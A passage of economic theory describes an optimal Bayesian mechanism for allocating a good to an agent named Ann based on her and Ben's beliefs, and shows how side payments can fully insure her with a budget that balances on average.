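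The best Bayesian mechanism gives Ann the good about 52.6% of the time, compared with 50% under the efficient rule. She gets nothing if her belief is below 3/8. If it is between 3/8 and 3/4, she gets the good whenever Ben's belief is at least 1/4, and above 3/4 she gets it under the efficient rule. For example, if Ann's belief is 0.4 and Ben's is 0.3, she gets the good although the combined evidence is against it. She accepts because she doesn't learn Ben's exact belief, and on average the good is worth having.

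The gain isn't uniform, since Ann now gets nothing if her belief is 0.3, even if Ben's is 0.9. If the designer gave her the good only when Ben was very confident, more optimistic types would claim to be pessimistic to get the same protection.

The designer would lose nothing if payments were allowed. Suppose the designer always gives Ann the good and also pays her 3 × (1 − 2s_B), where s_B is Ben's reported belief. If Ben's belief is 0.2, she receives 1.8, and if it is 0.9, she pays 2.4. The payment averages −1 when the quality is high and 1 when it is low, so it fully insures her against the good's quality. Every type of Ann is willing to take part. Her own report affects nothing, so the mechanism is ex-post incentive compatible. The payments average zero for the designer, consistent with Sato and Shirakawa's general result that a designer who can both pay and charge people can always allocate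 the good with a budget that balances on average.
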